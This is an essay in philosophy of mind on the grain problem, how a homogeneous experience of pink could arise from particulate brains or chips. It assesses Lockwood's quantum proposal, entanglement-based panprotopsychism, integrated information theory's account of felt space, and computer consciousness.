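Lockwood treats the brain as a quantum system, since nothing in quantum theory restricts it to small things. He supposes that consciousness belongs to a subsystem of the brain, which need not be a piece of tissue. For comparison, a physicist can account for all the motion of two balls joined by a spring by dividing it into the motions of the left and right balls, or into the movement of the pair as a whole and the stretching of the spring.

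He then claims that consciousness has a preferred set of compatible observables on this subsystem. Their possible values define an abstract space, much as latitude and longitude define the positions on a globe. Each point is a possible state of awareness, and the space of colours is one part of this larger space. When someone sees pink, the relevant observables have the values for pink, and she experiences as a quality the values that a physicist would write down as numbers.

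Lockwood compares the conscious subject to an observer in the theory of relativity. A passenger on a train says her suitcase is at rest, while someone on the platform says it is moving at 100 kilometres an hour. They describe the same suitcase from different frames of reference, and neither frame is the correct one. Similarly, Lockwood thinks a physiologist and a conscious subject describe the same brain state with different observables, and that quantum mechanics makes neither set more basic. He includes observables for every level of structure. On his view, a violin note sounds smooth because the subject's observables do not concern single ions, not because anything has blurred the ions.

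Lockwood hopes that describing the brain by different observables will help with all three of the differences he found between experience and the brain. He also compares the brain to a block of wood, which shows concentric rings when cut one way and roughly parallel, wavy lines when cut another. Someone who looks at either surface sees the wood itself, not a representation of it, and Lockwood wants introspection to work the same way. He calls the analogy very imperfect. It illustrates the difference in arrangement better than the loss of detail, because a microscope would show cells on both surfaces.

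Lockwood describes his proposal as a few hints towards a solution. He concedes that nothing in physics explains why any system should have a conscious point of view, so the proposal leaves open whether, for example, a computer could have one. He also concedes that nobody knows which observables are the preferred ones for consciousness. People know the answers, he writes, but have "no idea what the questions are". He therefore cannot give an example of a brain observable whose values are related to one another as colours are.

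### What would pick out the observables?

The comparison with relativity is weakest on what determines a brain's preferred observables. A passenger's frame of reference follows from her motion, which anyone can measure, but Lockwood names no corresponding physical fact about a brain.

The omission matters because the choice can change what someone experiences. *Multiplicity in Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics* (Marchildon, 2015) describes a later version of Lockwood's theory, from 1996, which covers brain states that do not point along any one of the preferred axes. It builds on the physicist Hugh Everett's view that every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs. Lockwood held that a person in such a brain state has many minds, each with one of the possible experiences, and that the experiences are weighted by the squares of the state's components. Suppose the four-site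 particle were the conscious subsystem, in its even state. If the preferred axes corresponded to sites, there would be four different experiences with a weight of 1/4 each, but if they corresponded to waves, the same physical state would give only one experience.

Lockwood accepted that physics does not favour any set of axes, and the physicist Lev Vaidman agrees in *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron* that the mind's role is to define the preferred set. But Barrett's *A Quantum-Mechanical Argument for Mind–Body Dualism* argues that the need for preferred axes pushes theories of quantum measurement towards a strong dualism. Lockwood, a materialist, could avoid dualism by proposing a basic law that links certain physical systems with certain observables, and he already thinks consciousness probably requires new laws.

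Without such a law, the proposal is too easy to satisfy. Any pure quantum state, however complicated, is a single element in some description, because we can always choose an axis that points along it. This is true of a stone as well as a brain. If we can choose the observables freely, matching a brain to an experience is therefore as trivial as Newman's match between pebbles and notes.

In *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014), Tegmark looks for a physical criterion by asking why observers perceive a world arranged in ordinary space rather than, say, in terms of waves. He suggests that they perceive the division of the world into parts that are strongly integrated internally and relatively independent of one another. This is the kind of principle Lockwood needs, but it is meant to explain why people perceive ordinary objects, and it does not yet determine which brain observable is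 the colour pink.

### Averages without quantum mechanics

Classical physics also allows a change of axes. Suppose four neurons each fire ten times a second. If we multiply the list (10, 10, 10, 10) by the four wave patterns in the same way as before, we get (20, 0, 0, 0), so one number again replaces four. Engineers use similar arithmetic to compress photographs.

So it is fair to ask what quantum mechanics adds. BLTC Research's *Naturalistic Panpsychism?* (1996), a sympathetic review of Lockwood's 1989 book, finds it unclear how quantum theory clarifies the relation between mind and matter. Lockwood could answer that the classical number 20 is nothing more than the four firing rates. He argued against Maxwell that nobody could be directly aware of such a high-level quantity without being aware of what underlies it.

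In the quantum example, by contrast, a particle has the same probability, 1/4, of being at each site whether it is in wave A or wave D. The waves differ only in the signs of their components, so someone who knew all the position probabilities still could not tell which wave the particle was in. The wave description therefore does more than summarize facts about position. This is a good reason to use quantum mechanics, provided the relations between the signs last long enough to matter in a brain.

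### Quantum states in warm tissue

Contact with the surroundings tends to destroy these relations, an effect called decoherence. If a water molecule bounces off the particle differently at each site, the molecule's path becomes a record of the particle's position. The particle then behaves as if it were at one site or another, with a probability of 1/4 for each. It is also equally likely to be in any of the four waves, so the wave description no longer has a single element.

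Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how fast decoherence happens in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross a membrane roughly ten nanometres thick. A neuron in a quantum combination of firing and resting would have all these ions on both sides at once. The combination would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds if it involved one ion, but only about 10⁻²⁰ seconds with a million, because any one of them can destroy it by interacting with its surroundings. Brain processes that matter for thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Tegmark adds that a better protected quantum system elsewhere in the brain would not help, because it would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons.

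Most of the dispute since then has concerned microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff proposed that microtubules perform quantum computations related to consciousness. Tegmark calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in combinations of firing and not firing, but objected that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model of microtubules. They calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and up to a tenth of a second if a gel and ordered water shield the tubes.

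*The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) points out that estimates for the same proposal now span twelve orders of magnitude. *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media* (2026) finds that Tegmark's result still holds for neurons, but is no longer an upper limit for microtubules if disturbances in their surroundings persist for long enough. This leaves open whether microtubules keep any quantum state that a cell could use.

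Some quantum theories of mind do not need long-lasting combinations. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark's paper of the same title, the physicist Henry Stapp said that his own theory relies on decoherence. Lockwood could also say that rapid decoherence does not refute him, since his rule assigns weights to experiences whether or not the brain has decohered.

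But decoherence causes a different problem for Lockwood. According to Tegmark, it favours certain observables, normally including position. Suppose that in a woman's brain, pink light puts a particle at site 1 and green light puts it at site 2. If her experience depended on waves, all four waves would have a weight of 1/4 in both cases, so her experiences would have the same weights whichever colour she was looking at. For her experience to track what is in front of her, the preferred observables must be fairly close to ones that survive decoherence, such as whether particular cells are firing, or averages over many cells. Physiologists already use these quantities, which behave classically. So Lockwood seems to need either the classical averages that he rejected or a conscious subsystem that somehow escapes decoherence.

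### One value and an expanse of pink

Even if scientists found the right observables, a single value would not amount to a homogeneous expanse, because it has no sides, whereas a pink wall has a left side and a right side that are both pink. A reader can tell that the list (1, 0, 0, 0) describes something uniform only by knowing that wave A has the same height at four neighbouring sites, which comes from the description in terms of position.

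The four-site example can also mislead because its four elements are components of one particle's state, not parts of a system. Four neurons, each either active or silent, have sixteen possible patterns of activity, so their joint state has sixteen components. If all four are active, one component is 1 and the other fifteen are 0. The list then has only one nonzero element, but there are still four active neurons, so reducing a list to one nonzero component does not turn many things into one.

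The proposal fits a violin note better than a wall, since a few values for pitch, loudness and timbre might describe how the note sounds at any moment. For the wall, Lockwood could add an observable for the colour of each small region of the visual field. If all of these observables had the value for pink, the experience would be like the floor of pink tiles that meets Sellars's definition of homogeneity. This seems to be Lockwood's best option, but he would still have to explain what makes two regions neighbours, since a set of colour values alone doesn't make a surface.

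He could instead use a few values for the colour, shape and size of the whole wall. But like the words "pink all over", these values would describe an expanse without forming one, and Dennett could accept them without any quantum mechanics.

### Entangled particles

In *Quantum panprotopsychism and the combination problem*, Gambini and Pullin (2024) offer a different quantum answer. Panprotopsychism is the view that basic physical entities have an inner nature that can make up experience when the entities are suitably arranged, but is not itself experience. Gambini and Pullin attribute this view's usual difficulties to an assumption from classical physics, that the states of the parts fix the state of the whole.

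Their main example is a pair of electrons. Each electron has a property called spin, and a measurement of the spin along any direction gives either "up" or "down". One possible state of the pair, the singlet, is

(up, down)/√2 − (down, up)/√2

where the first word in each bracket describes one electron and the second word describes the other. Neither electron has a definite spin in any direction, and each gives "up" half the time. Yet the pair has a total spin of exactly zero, and two experimenters who measure along the same direction always get opposite results. A plus sign in place of the minus sign gives another state, the triplet, whose total spin is not zero. Each electron on its own behaves just as it did before, so someone who examined the electrons separately could never discover which state the pair was in. Physicists call such pairs entangled.

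Two electrons in a singlet state have an exact total spin, although neither electron has an exact spin of its own. This supports Lockwood's view of levels better than his remark that a field has only averages over regions, because a large region's average might still depend entirely on the averages within it. The singlet also challenges Sellars's principle of reducibility. A defender of the principle can count entanglement as a relation between the electrons, but that relation does not follow from anything true of each electron separately.

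Gambini and Pullin suggest that an experience belongs to a large entangled system in the brain. If the system's particles have no definite properties of their own, the experience will show no trace of the individual particles. They also expect such a system to have enough variety for all the colours, sounds and smells. A state of n entangled spins can have 2ⁿ independent components, which is 1,024 for ten spins and more than a million for twenty. In *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025), Gambini concludes that the problem of granularity "would not arise", because the entangled system has only global properties.

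That conclusion is too strong. Electrons in a singlet still have their own mass and charge, and they can be in different laboratories. More importantly, the parts of a homogeneous expanse have its colour, whereas the electrons in the example have no definite spin. Entanglement might explain why an experience does not seem to consist of pieces, but it does not explain why pink seems to fill every part of a wall. Gambini and Pullin also need to say what a conscious system requires beyond entanglement, since they mention that the electrons in any atom with several electrons are entangled.

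They say that the entangled states must extend across large regions of the brain and interact with its neurons, and that nobody has yet identified a system that does this. Their favourite candidate comes from the physicist Matthew Fisher, who proposed that the brain stores quantum information in the nuclear spins of phosphorus atoms, which interact only weakly with their surroundings. Fisher estimated that the spins keep their quantum state for about a second in solution and about 10⁵ seconds, or more than a day, inside clusters called Posner molecules. If entangled molecules entered different neurons and then broke apart, they might make those neurons fire in a correlated way.

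Gambini and Pullin cite experiments in which two isotopes of lithium had opposite effects on rats' behaviour. The isotopes have nearly the same chemistry but different nuclear spins. The result is intriguing, but the isotopes also differ in mass, and even an effect of nuclear spin would not show that entanglement extends across a brain.

The structure of experience remains largely unexplained. In *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* (2024), Gambini and Pullin propose that animals evolved well-organized perceptions because these helped them identify things and survive. Natural selection may explain why a useful visual field would spread through a population, but it doesn't explain which entangled state would be an experience of a pink square and which an experience of a green triangle.

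According to Gambini, an experience begins with the event that puts the entangled system into a state and ends when that state produces an event in the neurons. A woman who describes a pink wall while she looks at it would need a series of entangled states, since each one ends when it affects her neurons. Gambini would have to explain why the pink seems continuous to her.

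## A grid of connected units as a model of felt space

Lockwood's colour values don't explain what makes two regions of a pink wall neighbours. Haun and Tononi (2019) try to explain this in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* They argue that an experience of an extended scene consists of a great many parts with certain relations to one another. Separate units, such as neurons, can have the same relations if they are connected in a grid.

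Their argument relies on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. The theory identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects inside a physical system. A set of units belongs to this structure only if the set as a whole has a cause and an effect within the system beyond those its members have separately. To test this, theorists calculate what would happen if the set were cut in two. If the pieces would constrain the system's earlier or later states just as well as the whole set does, the set doesn't belong to the structure. A set that passes corresponds to something distinguishable in the experience, and two such sets are related if their causes or effects overlap.

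### A row of four units

Haun and Tononi start from experience. Someone looking at the night sky can pick out regions of any size, from a single star to the whole sky. Haun and Tononi call these regions spots. They think a spot is there whether or not anything marks it, because a star can appear only where there was already a dark spot for it to fill.

Three relations among spots matter most. One spot includes another if the second lies entirely within the first. Two spots are connected if they partly overlap and the overlap is itself a spot. They fuse if they partly overlap and together exactly make up a larger spot.

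Felt space requires spots of every size. If there were only the smallest spots, nobody would experience them as parts of anything, and if there were only the largest, the space would be undifferentiated. With the largest and smallest but none between, the small spots would belong to one whole but have no particular order.

Suppose four units, A, B, C and D, form a row, and each affects itself and its immediate neighbours. There are 15 ways to choose one or more of them. In a simplified version of the account, a choice gives a spot only if its units form an unbroken run. A and D together are not a spot, for example, because no connection joins them and so nothing is lost by separating them. That leaves ten spots:

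| Units in the spot | Spots |
| --- | --- |
| One | A, B, C, D |
| Two | AB, BC, CD |
| Three | ABC, BCD |
| Four | ABCD |

These ten spots form 45 pairs. In 25 pairs one spot includes the other, as ABC includes AB, and in 15 the spots do not overlap at all. The other five pairs partly overlap:

| Pair | Overlap (connection) | Combined spot (fusion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AB and BC | B | ABC |
| BC and CD | C | BCD |
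| AB and BCD | B | ABCD |
| ABC and CD | C | ABCD |
| ABC and BCD | BC | ABCD |

Haun and Tononi define other spatial features from these relations. The distance between two spots depends on the smallest spot that includes both, so A is nearer to B (AB) than to D (ABCD). A spot's size is the number of spots it includes, which is two for AB and five for ABC. A spot's boundary consists of the smallest spots connected to it. ABCD has no boundary, which fits the fact that the visual field does not seem to have anything beyond its edge.

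None of these definitions depends on where the units are. If someone rewired the row so that A connected to C, C to B, and B to D, AC would become a spot and AB would stop being one, although no unit had moved. This helps with the case of the rope whose two halves activate different hemispheres, because Haun and Tononi, unlike Maxwell, specify which connections make distant cells neighbours. They are the lateral connections, which run sideways between cells in the map-like areas of the cortex.

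For the full calculation, Haun and Tononi simulated a row of eight units, all switched off. Of the 255 possible sets, 133 passed the test, although a row of eight has only 36 unbroken runs. Some of the sets that passed have small gaps, such as B, D and E. The 133 sets had 7,976 relations between pairs and more than 870,000 among groups of three. Connection, fusion and inclusion held for 117 of the sets in at least one direction, towards larger spots or smaller ones. When Haun and Tononi rewired the units more or less at random, 153 sets passed, but none had all three relations in both directions.

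The review *Integrated information theory* (2026) calls this link between neural structure and spatial experience a notable achievement. The match is not very surprising, because runs of units overlap as stretches of a line do. The more substantial claim is that these runs have causes and effects of their own and that random wiring does not produce the same pattern. But the visual cortex is far too large for the calculation, so its causal structure remains a guess based on small models.

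### Extension without endless division

A finite grid has smallest spots, so a space made this way cannot be divided forever. Extension is also not ultimately homogeneous on this account, because Haun and Tononi do not count the smallest spots as extended.

The space can still be free of gaps. Any division of the row of four into a left part and a right part has at least one spot lying across it, as BC lies across the division between B and C. If the connection between B and C were missing, no spot would lie across that division, and the theory would treat the two halves as separate systems rather than as one space with a gap.

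The grid can also explain why people notice no gaps. Haun and Tononi think that attending to a region highlights a whole group of spots, so nobody can pick out the individual elements. A person's visual field could therefore seem continuous to her even though it had smallest parts. She would be right that it had no gaps, but wrong to conclude that she could divide it indefinitely.

This reverses part of Lockwood's problem. He thought a violin note had far fewer elements than the brain activity behind it, whereas Haun and Tononi think even a blank canvas has vastly more elements than the grid has units. They argue that the canvas seems simple because people can describe it in two words to listeners who already know what space feels like.

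But this answer weakens the case for requiring a match at all. If introspection misses nearly all the structure of an experience, a person's report that the experience is smooth is poor evidence of its structure. Haun and Tononi can reply that people can check the larger spots by attending to two overlapping regions and then to their overlap. That is good evidence that people can make these distinctions when they try. Dennett would say it does not show that all the spots were already in the experience, just as the visitor's ability to inspect each portrait of Marilyn does not show that she had already seen them all in detail.

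### An even colour on the grid

Haun and Tononi set colour aside, suggesting only that small groups of closely connected units, repeated at every position in the grid, might account for it. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, call the structure such a group would produce a kernel. A kernel for pink would have its own internal relations, but a person could not discover them by introspection. To have a place in the visual field, the kernel would also need relations to the spots. Without those relations, Grasso and colleagues suggest, all the colours a person saw would be superimposed, somewhat as smells are.

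On this view, an evenly pink wall would involve the same kind of kernel at every position. The wall would be ultimately homogeneous, like the floor of indivisible pink tiles, but only if "part" means a region of the wall as the person sees it. The elements inside a kernel are also parts of the experience, and presumably none of them is pink. Sellars would ask how they could make up even one pink tile. Grasso and colleagues call their answer a conjecture, and nobody has yet calculated a kernel for any colour.

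The grid does better at separating extension from colour. In the simulation every unit was off, yet the row had its full spatial structure, because a silent unit that could fire still has causes and effects. A dark or blank scene can therefore feel extended even if no activity spreads across the cortex. Levinson and colleagues did not find such spreading, but this does not count against this part of the theory.

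Von der Heydt's finding is harder to reconcile with kernels. He found that cells in monkeys keep responding to a green spot under conditions in which people see only the surrounding yellow. If those cells belong to the kernels, the kernels at the spot should not produce yellow. Grasso and colleagues could place the relevant kernels in other areas, but they would need independent evidence for this.

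Uneven activity creates a smaller problem for the model. When Haun and Tononi switched on the middle four units to represent a bright patch, the number of sets that were extended in at least one direction fell from 117 to 75. They interpret this as a patch that stands out more in a scene that still feels spatial. But a light in the sky does not seem to make the sky much less extended. They note that the effect depends on how the units respond to their inputs, so a different model might avoid it.

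### Changing connections but not activity

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that changing lateral connections would change felt space even if neural activity stayed the same. The theory also predicts that disabling silent cells would affect the experience, even though they would not have fired anyway.

Song, Haun and Tononi (2017), in *Plasticity in the Structure of Visual Space*, tried to strengthen lateral connections in 30 volunteers. Two small dots, one above the other, flashed together to the right of where each volunteer was looking. Similar paired stimulation strengthens these connections in cats. Before and after this training, volunteers compared the distance between two dots on the trained side with that between two dots on the other side.

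After training, dots on the trained side looked closer together. The effect was greatest, at 3.5 per cent, when the training dots were 4.4 degrees apart, and smaller at shorter or longer distances. A separation of 4.4 degrees corresponds to about 12 millimetres in the primary visual cortex, which lateral connections can span. Song and colleagues also report a contraction of 7.2 per cent at the separation that produced the largest effect in each person. That figure is probably too high, since choosing the largest of seven noisy measurements tends to select one inflated by chance.

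The dependence on separation is good evidence for lateral connections, because a general change in attention would not obviously produce it. But Song and colleagues did not measure connections, and they acknowledge that they could not rule out changes in attention or in signals from other areas. Nor did they show that activity stayed the same while felt distance changed. Hisakata, Nishida and Johnston (2016), in *An Adaptable Metric Shapes Perceptual Space*, had already found that looking at a large field of random dots can make two dots seem closer together. Felt distance can therefore change, but several mechanisms could explain how.

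Later tests compare integrated information theory with predictive processing theories, which hold that the brain perceives by building a model of the world and correcting it against the senses. In *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026) planned three experiments with 32 people in each. Less cortex serves the blind spot than a comparable region elsewhere, so integrated information theory predicts that distances across it should look shorter. Predictive processing theories predict little or no distortion, because the brain's model should compensate. Abbatecola and colleagues cite earlier studies that found little or none, which favours predictive processing, although those studies were designed for a different question.

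Another test involves patients who have lost part of their visual field through damage to the early visual cortex. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* (Haun, Monai and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test whether two dots on opposite sides of the blind region look closer together than two dots equally far apart in a healthy region. Integrated information theory predicts that they should, as if a piece had been cut out of a cloth and the edges sewn together. Clinicians have reported that objects spanning such a region can look compressed, but the only earlier attempt to assess the effect directly involved two patients. Haun and colleagues were still collecting data when they submitted the protocol, which was published in November 2026.

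A contraction would support the view that felt space depends on early visual cortex. It would be weaker evidence that felt space depends on connections in particular, because the damage also destroys cells and their activity.

The strictest form of the prediction may be impossible to test by asking people. Two people whose brains had exactly the same activity from some moment on would say the same things about space, even if their brains' connections differed. *Of maps and grids* also separates experience from behaviour. A grid and a map without lateral connections can both direct an eye to a bright dot, but according to the theory only the grid has the structure of felt space. Experimenters can change connections and then show people new dots, but the new dots will produce different activity, which could itself explain any change in the reports.

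### Matching structures

Haun and Tononi's work belongs to a wider search for structural matches between experience and the brain. Sascha Benjamin Fink, Lukas Kob and Holger Lyre argued in 2021 that such a match should constrain which brain activity counts as the correlate of an experience. If orange looks more like red than like blue, the corresponding brain states should be related in a similar way. A correlation between one experience and one brain state would then not be enough to make that state the experience's correlate.

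Their proposal fits well with Rosenthal's map of discriminable colours. It also resembles Naotsugu Tsuchiya's Qualia Structure programme, which Grasso and colleagues describe as an attempt to build a periodic table of experienced qualities from people's judgments of similarity. All three compare different experiences, whereas Haun and Tononi study relations within a single experience. The grain problem requires relations within an experience, since knowing that pink resembles red does not tell us whether a pink expanse has gaps.

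Researchers also have to decide which mathematical features belong to an experience. Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig have proposed that a structure belongs to experience only if some aspect of the experience changes exactly when the structure is not preserved. By this test, if replacing a mathematical continuum with a very fine grid would change nothing in the experience of an expanse of pink, endless divisibility belongs to the description and not to the pink. But people's reports could not settle whether the experience would change, any more than they could for the square of olo.

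The main objection to the programme is that two things can have the same relations but different qualities, or no felt quality at all. Four consecutive days have the same structure as the row of four units. The pairs Monday–Tuesday and Tuesday–Wednesday overlap on Tuesday and together make up a three-day stretch, but nobody thinks the days feel extended. Relations can also leave qualities undetermined. Reversing the row to read D, C, B, A preserves every inclusion, connection and fusion, so these relations alone do not distinguish left from right.

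Defenders can answer the second point by including more relations. The visual field is also related to the felt space of the body, which may break the symmetry. Colours are related unevenly, so there may be no way to swap red and green while keeping all their similarities to other colours. If every quality has a unique place in the full structure, its relations are enough to identify it. But relations could identify a quality without being all there is to it, so defenders need a further argument that a quality is nothing more than its place in the structure.

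Grasso and colleagues do make this stronger claim, which they summarize as "all quality is structure". They would say that the week is irrelevant because its days are not a system of causes and effects. For the same reason, on their theory, a computer simulating a person's spatial behaviour would not thereby experience space. They also argue that differences in causal relations can explain differences in quality. In a grid with two-way connections, a set has its cause and effect on the same units, which results in felt space. If the connections run one way, the cause and effect fall on different units, which results in the felt flow of time.

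They think that if they are right about space and time, it is reasonable to infer that colours are structures too. This inference is weak, because a structural account was most likely to succeed for space and time. Being between two things, or before another, is already a relation, while pink does not seem to be one. Maxwell regarded continuity as structural, so he could accept the whole account of the grid and still hold that the pink belongs to the intrinsic nature of whatever has the structure.

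## A digital computer processing a uniform patch of pink

A computer that processes a picture of something pink is a useful test case for the theories because engineers can list its parts, whereas nobody can list all the parts of the brain state a person is in when she sees something pink. An example is a picture of a pink square four pixels wide and four pixels high.

### The patch at different levels

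Computers commonly represent a colour by three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. One standard pink is (255, 192, 203). A bit-map of the patch is a list of sixteen copies of this triple. The list is uniform only down to the triples, because the number 192 by itself does not stand for pink. The list resembles the floor of indivisible pink tiles, except that the triples are not pink.

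A run-length code saves space by recording how many times a colour repeats. The patch becomes four numbers, 16, 255, 192 and 203, which describe the same uniform picture although they are all different.

A drawing program may store only an instruction to fill the square between two corners with pink. Nothing in the instruction is uniform, but its content comes closest to what Sellars meant by ultimate homogeneity, because it applies to every point in the square. However far a user zooms in, the program draws more pink, whereas the bit-map gives a colour for sixteen places and for nothing smaller.

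Neural networks, which many programs use to recognize pictures, can respond unevenly to an even patch. Suppose each unit in the first layer averages the red values of a pixel and its eight neighbours, and the designer has surrounded the picture with zeros, a common practice. The four units in the middle each average nine values of 255 and get 255. A unit at an edge covers only six pixels of the patch and gets 170, and a unit at a corner covers four and gets about 113. In a later layer, a single unit might become active whenever the picture contains a pink square anywhere, and nothing about that unit is spread out or repeated.

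The circuits represent each number as a row of eight high or low voltages. In binary, 255 is 11111111, 192 is 11000000 and 203 is 11001011, so a pink pixel takes fifteen high voltages and nine low ones. In the usual kind of main memory, a tiny capacitor holds each high voltage as a charge of tens of thousands of electrons. The charge leaks, so the memory has to renew it more than ten times a second. The pattern of charge that stores the uniform patch therefore varies across space and over time.

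Only the bit-map contains a repeated element for each part of the patch, and a program can convert the patch to another format without changing anything on the screen. So a computer can treat a patch as pink throughout without containing anything that is pink, or even uniform, throughout. This supports Dennett's claim that a representation of something homogeneous need not be homogeneous. It does not show that the computer experiences pink, or settle whether a system that did would need more than this kind of representation.

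### What the functionalist can ignore

A functionalist would say that the patch's physical grain is irrelevant because only its role in the system matters, but "role" can mean several things. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts objections to computer consciousness by three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished: what a system computes, what method it uses, and how physical parts carry out the method.

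The bit-map and the run-length code can produce the same picture by different methods. If a user turns the sixth pixel green, only one triple in the bit-map changes, but the run-length code replaces its single run of sixteen pink pixels with runs of five pink, one green and ten pink. A functionalist who thinks only inputs and outputs matter would say the choice of format makes no difference to experience, while one who thinks the method matters could say it might. Both would ignore the electrons, except as a means of carrying out the method, so neither would expect a system's physical grain to show up in its experience.

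Lockwood argues that causal roles do not explain felt qualities. If functionalism were true, he says, a being with unlimited powers of reasoning could work out a person's mental states from a complete physical description of her, since the description would determine which roles her brain states play. He thinks no such being could work out what her experience is like, or even that she is aware of anything. By the same argument, someone with a complete list of the computer's voltages might work out that the program classifies the patch as pink and as lighter than red, but not whether the computer experiences pink.

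Lockwood admits that this argument appeals to intuition. A functionalist can answer that nobody has reasoned through a complete description of a brain, so nobody is well placed to say what would follow from one. But the intuition is hard to dismiss, because it is unclear what further fact about the voltages could explain the pink. The argument concerns only the pink, however, so it leaves the functionalist's explanation of smoothness intact. It applies equally to a complete description of neurons.

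Even if functionalism is false, computers might still be conscious. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, reports an analogy from Ron Chrisley. Being a McLaren is not enough to make a car win a Grand Prix, but a McLaren can still win one. According to the paper, Chrisley therefore thinks we should ask whether computation can be one necessary part of a set of conditions that together produce consciousness.

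### Cells and chips

Sellars's argument is about particles, and brains and chips both consist of them, so the argument is exactly as strong if we replace "cortex" with "chip" in each step. If it succeeds, an experience of pink is not identical to an arrangement of colourless particles in either a brain or a chip. If it fails for brains because an arrangement of particles can represent a homogeneous expanse, it fails for chips for the same reason.

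The size of the parts doesn't favour brains either. Neighbouring transistors in an advanced chip are roughly 50 nanometres apart, while neighbouring cells in the cortex are several hundred times farther apart. If a finer grain came closer to the smoothness of experience, chips would come closer than brains.

Someone who accepts Sellars's conclusion and becomes a dualist can still believe that computers could be conscious. Campero and colleagues cite Chalmers's argument that even if experience is not physical, the right computational organization might produce it by a law of nature. Such a law could apply to silicon as well as to cells.

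Russellian monists also have no obvious reason to favor brains over chips. If electrons have a hidden nature that contributes to experience, then the electrons in chips have it too, since any electron can take the place of any other. Campero and colleagues mention a possible version of panpsychism in which only things made of carbon have the right intrinsic nature. But carbon and silicon atoms consist of the same kinds of particles, so its defenders would have to explain why combining them into carbon makes the difference.

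Sellars's remedy distinguishes between systems, because he expected the sensings in brains to affect how matter behaves. Engineers design chips assuming that electrons obey ordinary physics, and a transistor would produce errors if its electrons did not. The reliability of chips is therefore evidence that they contain no sensings. But physiologists have found no departures from ordinary physics in neurons either, so at present this evidence gives little reason to think that brains contain sensings and chips don't.

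### Fields, observables and connections

Anyone who favours cells over chips as a basis for experience has to add a premise about what experience depends on, such as the electromagnetic field. According to Campero and colleagues, McFadden has predicted that artificial intelligence based on conventional computing will never be conscious, because it lacks the unity that he thinks a field gives to experience.

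Chips have electric fields too, and in most transistors a voltage on one terminal produces a field that turns a current on or off. Designers try to prevent fields in one part of a chip from disturbing the signals in another, so a chip's field does not normally coordinate its parts as McFadden thinks the brain's field does.

That is a feature of the design, not of digital hardware as such. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex reported using artificial evolution to configure part of a reprogrammable digital chip to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. Some of the chip's cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. They probably influenced the other cells through electromagnetic coupling or the power supply. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* cites evolved circuits that use electromagnetic effects as a counterexample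 to a sharp distinction between digital and analogue. So a field theory may exclude ordinary computers, but it leaves open whether engineers could build a chip with a suitable field.

Lockwood's appeal to quantum observables does not rule out consciousness even in ordinary computers, since a chip is as much a quantum system as a brain is. Whether a chip is conscious would depend on which systems have preferred observables, and Lockwood has no law that determines this.

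Gambini and Pullin's theory, on which an experience belongs to a large entangled system, seems to rule out experience in ordinary computers. But on present evidence it might make quantum computers better candidates for experience than brains, because physicists have entangled dozens of components in quantum computers, while nobody has shown that entanglement extends across a brain.

Integrated information theory gives a clearer answer, because it makes experience depend on how parts affect one another. In the grid that Haun and Tononi use to explain felt space, a 4 by 4 square would have 24 connections between neighbouring units. In ordinary memory, the cells that store one pixel do not directly affect the cells that store the next. Cutting the stored patch in two would therefore not change what either half did, so the theory does not treat the patch as a single expanse.

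Programming the computer to simulate the grid would not help. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analysed pairs of small systems made of on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other exactly. They found that, according to the theory, the two could behave identically without having the same experience, whatever the simulated system did. They concluded that a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, and possibly even her neurons, without reproducing her experience.

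Campero and colleagues explain that a simulated network may be richly connected, but the components that run the simulation, such as a processor that takes one step at a time, are not connected in the same way. They reproduce an example of three networks, each with three units, that all count eight signals and then produce an output. The theory treats one network as a single system with a rich structure and another as two smaller systems.

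*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that, under the theory, an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious as people are if its causal structure were similar enough to a human brain's. A chip with sixteen units physically connected in a grid might therefore come closer to experiencing space than a supercomputer running a perfect simulation of a brain.

This makes it even harder to test the theory by asking people. A perfect simulation of a woman looking at the patch would also report that it looked extended and had no gaps, but according to the theory its report would be false. Defenders can reply that a true theory might have this consequence.

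### Continuous brains and digital machines

Digital computers work with a limited set of values, while the voltage across a neuron's membrane can vary continuously. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru made this difference part of a theory they call biological computationalism, published in December 2025. They describe three features of computation in brains in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). Such computation combines separate events, such as impulses, with continuous changes in voltages and chemicals. Its scales, from ion channels to the whole brain, do not divide neatly into software and hardware. Its organization reflects the need to save energy.

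They think that if consciousness depends on this kind of computation, materials other than living tissue might support it too, but improving the programs that run on digital computers may not be enough. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* describes them as proposing new hardware that combines continuous and discrete processes and whose memory depends on its physical history.

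The theory is mainly about what brains can do, and it does little to explain the smoothness of pink, because a continuously changing voltage can represent something jagged. Milinkovic and Aru also say that no single scale of activity underlies consciousness. If ion channels are as much a part of consciousness as large-scale activity is, it is harder to explain why a person who sees pink is not aware of anything that resembles an ion channel.

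A common reply is that digital values can be as precise as anyone needs. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) compares digitizing a brain process to digitizing music. Converting a continuous signal into steps introduces errors, but they don't matter if they are smaller than the random variation already in the signal.

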